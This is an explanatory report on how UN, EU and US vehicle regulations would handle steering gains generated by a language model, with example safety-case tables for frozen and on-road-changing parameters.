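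Global Technical Regulation 26 is the parallel text for countries such as the United States that don't use UN approvals. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country starts its own process to adopt some or all of such a text, and can report that it is unable to. *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, likewise expects the rules to take effect only through national procedures. NHTSA is also rewriting its guidance on automated driving, with planned chapters that include safety cases and improvements after a vehicle is on the road. The guidance will be voluntary, and the comment period runs until July 2027.

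The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles, and a 2026 amendment by the Commission brings several definitions closer to the UN's. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the detailed duties for high-risk AI don't apply directly to cars or tractors, but the Commission has to take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

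### Is a new gain a software update?

None of these rules appears to have a provision specifically for parameters that a model generates while the vehicle is driving. R156 comes closest, because it counts a change to configuration parameters as a software update. According to the copy in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, it covers cars, lorries, trailers and agricultural tractors that allow software updates.

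Zastrow (2021), in slides from the carmaker Stellantis, explains that the system identifies approved software by a separate number for each regulation, such as "R79SWIN 0024" for a version of the steering software. The manufacturer tells the authority which version it wants to install on cars already sold, and inspectors can later check whether a car has an authorised version. This suits frozen parameters well. If engineers replace a set of gains, they assess the effect on the approved steering, obtain approval where necessary and record the new version.

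Under a strict application of the same procedure, a language model that revises the gains every 5 seconds would be making 720 updates an hour. If an update during a drive might be unsafe, R156 also requires the manufacturer to ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle during installation. An update that changes the gains in the middle of a bend can't meet that condition.

A manufacturer could reply that the gains are working values, like the changing wheel-slip estimates in anti-lock brakes, rather than software versions. The approval would then cover the rule that produces the values. This reply is convincing if the approved documents define all the permitted values and the assessor has evidence for the whole range, but not if the language model may return any number.

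UN regulators know that the question is open. GlobalAutoRegs lists "software parameter adaptation" among the topics for the second phase of work on R185, together with AI systems that perform the whole driving task in a single model. The phrase could mean anything from settings for left-hand traffic to controller gains that a model generates. The working group has until January 2029 to deliver its draft proposals, so a manufacturer can't count on a clear answer soon.

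### A safety case for frozen parameters

Suppose a language model writes steering gains for a driver-supervised lane-keeping system that works up to 20 m/s (72 km/h). It returns a lateral gain of 0.025 and a heading gain of 0.52. The earlier calculation shows that, with these gains, the steering loop becomes unstable if the car travels more than 6.7 metres before the steering responds. At 20 m/s, the car travels that far in 0.34 seconds. Engineers measure a shorter dead time of 0.2 seconds.

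The manufacturer could therefore claim that the steering loop is stable at every speed up to 20 m/s as long as the dead time stays below 0.3 seconds. A real safety case would use a more detailed vehicle model and would also cover collisions, lane departures and braking. Its structure could look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The permitted parameters are exactly these two gains | The controller refuses any others and switches off above 20 m/s | Specification with units and signs, tests of the refusal |
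| The loop is stable with up to 0.3 s of dead time | A proof covers every speed in the range | Proof file and the result of a qualified checker |
| The car behaves like the model | Engineers compare the two for different loads, tyres and roads | Results from the real steering hardware and a test track |
| A wrong command stays manageable | Command caps and a separate fallback don't depend on the gains | Tests with deliberately bad gains |
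| Every car has the approved version | Each release has one identification number | Release record and digital fingerprint of the file |
| Nobody can change the gains unnoticed | The car loads only files with the manufacturer's digital signature | Attempted attacks by a separate team |
| Engineers can reconstruct an incident | The car records its motion, commands and software version | Tests of the recorder |
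| The assumptions hold as cars age | Cars measure their own dead time, and the manufacturer acts at 0.25 s | Fleet data and a procedure for switching the system off |

The language model doesn't appear in any row, but the manufacturer should still keep the prompt, the model version and the reply. If engineers later find a reversed sign in one set of numbers, those records show which other sets came from the same prompt.

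Changes to the car affect this safety case far more than changes to the language model. If the carmaker buys a steering motor with a dead time of 0.35 seconds, the proof no longer applies, even if the controller gains are unchanged. Change control therefore has to link each parameter set to the hardware, tyres, loads and speeds that its evidence covers.

### A safety case for parameters that change on the road

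If the language model stays active, the safety case must make a much broader claim, that the vehicle will remain within its safety limits whatever the model returns and whenever it returns it. No sample of good answers could establish this, so the argument must rest on the parts of the system that restrict the answers.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car uses only permitted parameters | The language model picks an entry from a fixed catalogue, and ordinary code rejects everything else | Review and exhaustive tests of that code |
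| Every entry and every switch is safe | Proofs include the dead time, the speed range and the minimum time between switches | Proof files and checker results |
| The car survives a bad choice | An independent fallback works with the worst permitted entry | Level D development records, tests with random and hostile choices |
| The system works beyond the model | Tests cover realistic prompts and whole sequences of choices | Results counted by prompt and by parameter set |
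| The tested system is the one on the road | The model, its prompt and the catalogue change only together, as one release | Version records and a copy of the model under the manufacturer's control |
| Engineers can reconstruct every choice | The car stores each input, answer, rejection and intervention with its time | Replays of recorded drives |
| Text from outside can't loosen a limit | The language model has no write access to limits or catalogue | Attacks through passenger requests and road signs |
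| Problems appear early | The car returns to one fixed entry after repeated interventions | Fleet data and tests of the return |

The sixth row requires a lot of data. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 400 hours a year would load 288 million parameter sets annually. People can't review that many, so software has to find the unusual ones. Even if one set in a million were dangerous, the fleet would load 288 dangerous ones a year.

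Monitoring in service should check the assumptions in the safety case. If the safety case assumes that the fallback acts no more than once in 1,000 hours, the manufacturer should count how often the fallback acts and investigate when the rate is higher. A rising number of rejected answers could mean that the model is receiving requests that nobody tested.

General driving measures can help too, though they are less precise. A European Commission paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs tested two of them on recorded human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Judged by distance to the vehicle ahead, a randomly chosen crash looked riskier than a randomly chosen normal drive 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to show a trend across a fleet, but not to show that an individual parameter set is safe. Following distance also cannot be used to detect a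 car starting to swing on an empty road.

This second safety case includes most of the first, because the fixed entry the car returns to needs its own proof and tests. The extra work lets the manufacturer build a car that adapts better to its passengers and the road. But the language model provides no evidence of safety, so the extra work is hard to justify for any benefit that a few fixed settings could provide.

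### Do the existing rules suffice?

One argument for leaving the rules alone is that regulators have always approved the vehicle without asking how its engineers chose each gain. A car that swings out of its lane is equally dangerous whether an engineer or a language model chose the gain, and the same tests and proofs can detect the problem. Controllers that adjust their own numbers to speed have also long existed. The terms of reference for the next phase of the UN work require proposals to be technology-neutral, so a special rule for language models would go against regulators' chosen approach.

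This argument is right for frozen parameters. They don't change, so an assessor can examine them, and ISO 26262 already has categories for calibration data and for unqualified tools.

The opposing case is that an assessor can judge only a definite controller, and a language model that writes new values during the drive produces controllers that didn't exist when the authority approved the vehicle. Their quality can depend on a prompt, a camera image and a model version that no inspector sees. Assessors may also lack the expertise. According to a proposal to the UN forum, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, approval authorities have no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI for safety-critical functions. A later paper from the UN's AI group, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, adds that current rules may need review for the testing and updating of AI. GlobalAutoRegs records that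 the group's reference document was still a draft in September 2026.

Gaps in R185 make a weak safety case harder to reject. Some of its requirements have no matching instructions for assessment, according to a British paper from September 2026. Because R185 sets few fixed tests, much depends on whether the assessor notices that a proof leaves out the dead time.

The Netherlands has proposed auditing a company's methods for developing, checking and changing AI instead of adding tests for each product. One stated advantage is that manufacturers wouldn't need a new approval for every model update. Such an audit could uncover missing version records or careless testing, but it can't show that a particular set of gains is stable. For braking and steering, it would be a poor substitute for evidence about the controller.

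The objections are much weaker if the approval covers every parameter set the language model may choose, every permitted switch between those sets, and the fallback that takes over when a choice turns out badly. The authority can then examine a definite system under the existing rules. If the language model may write values outside the approved range, no current rule lets the authority approve them before the car drives on them.
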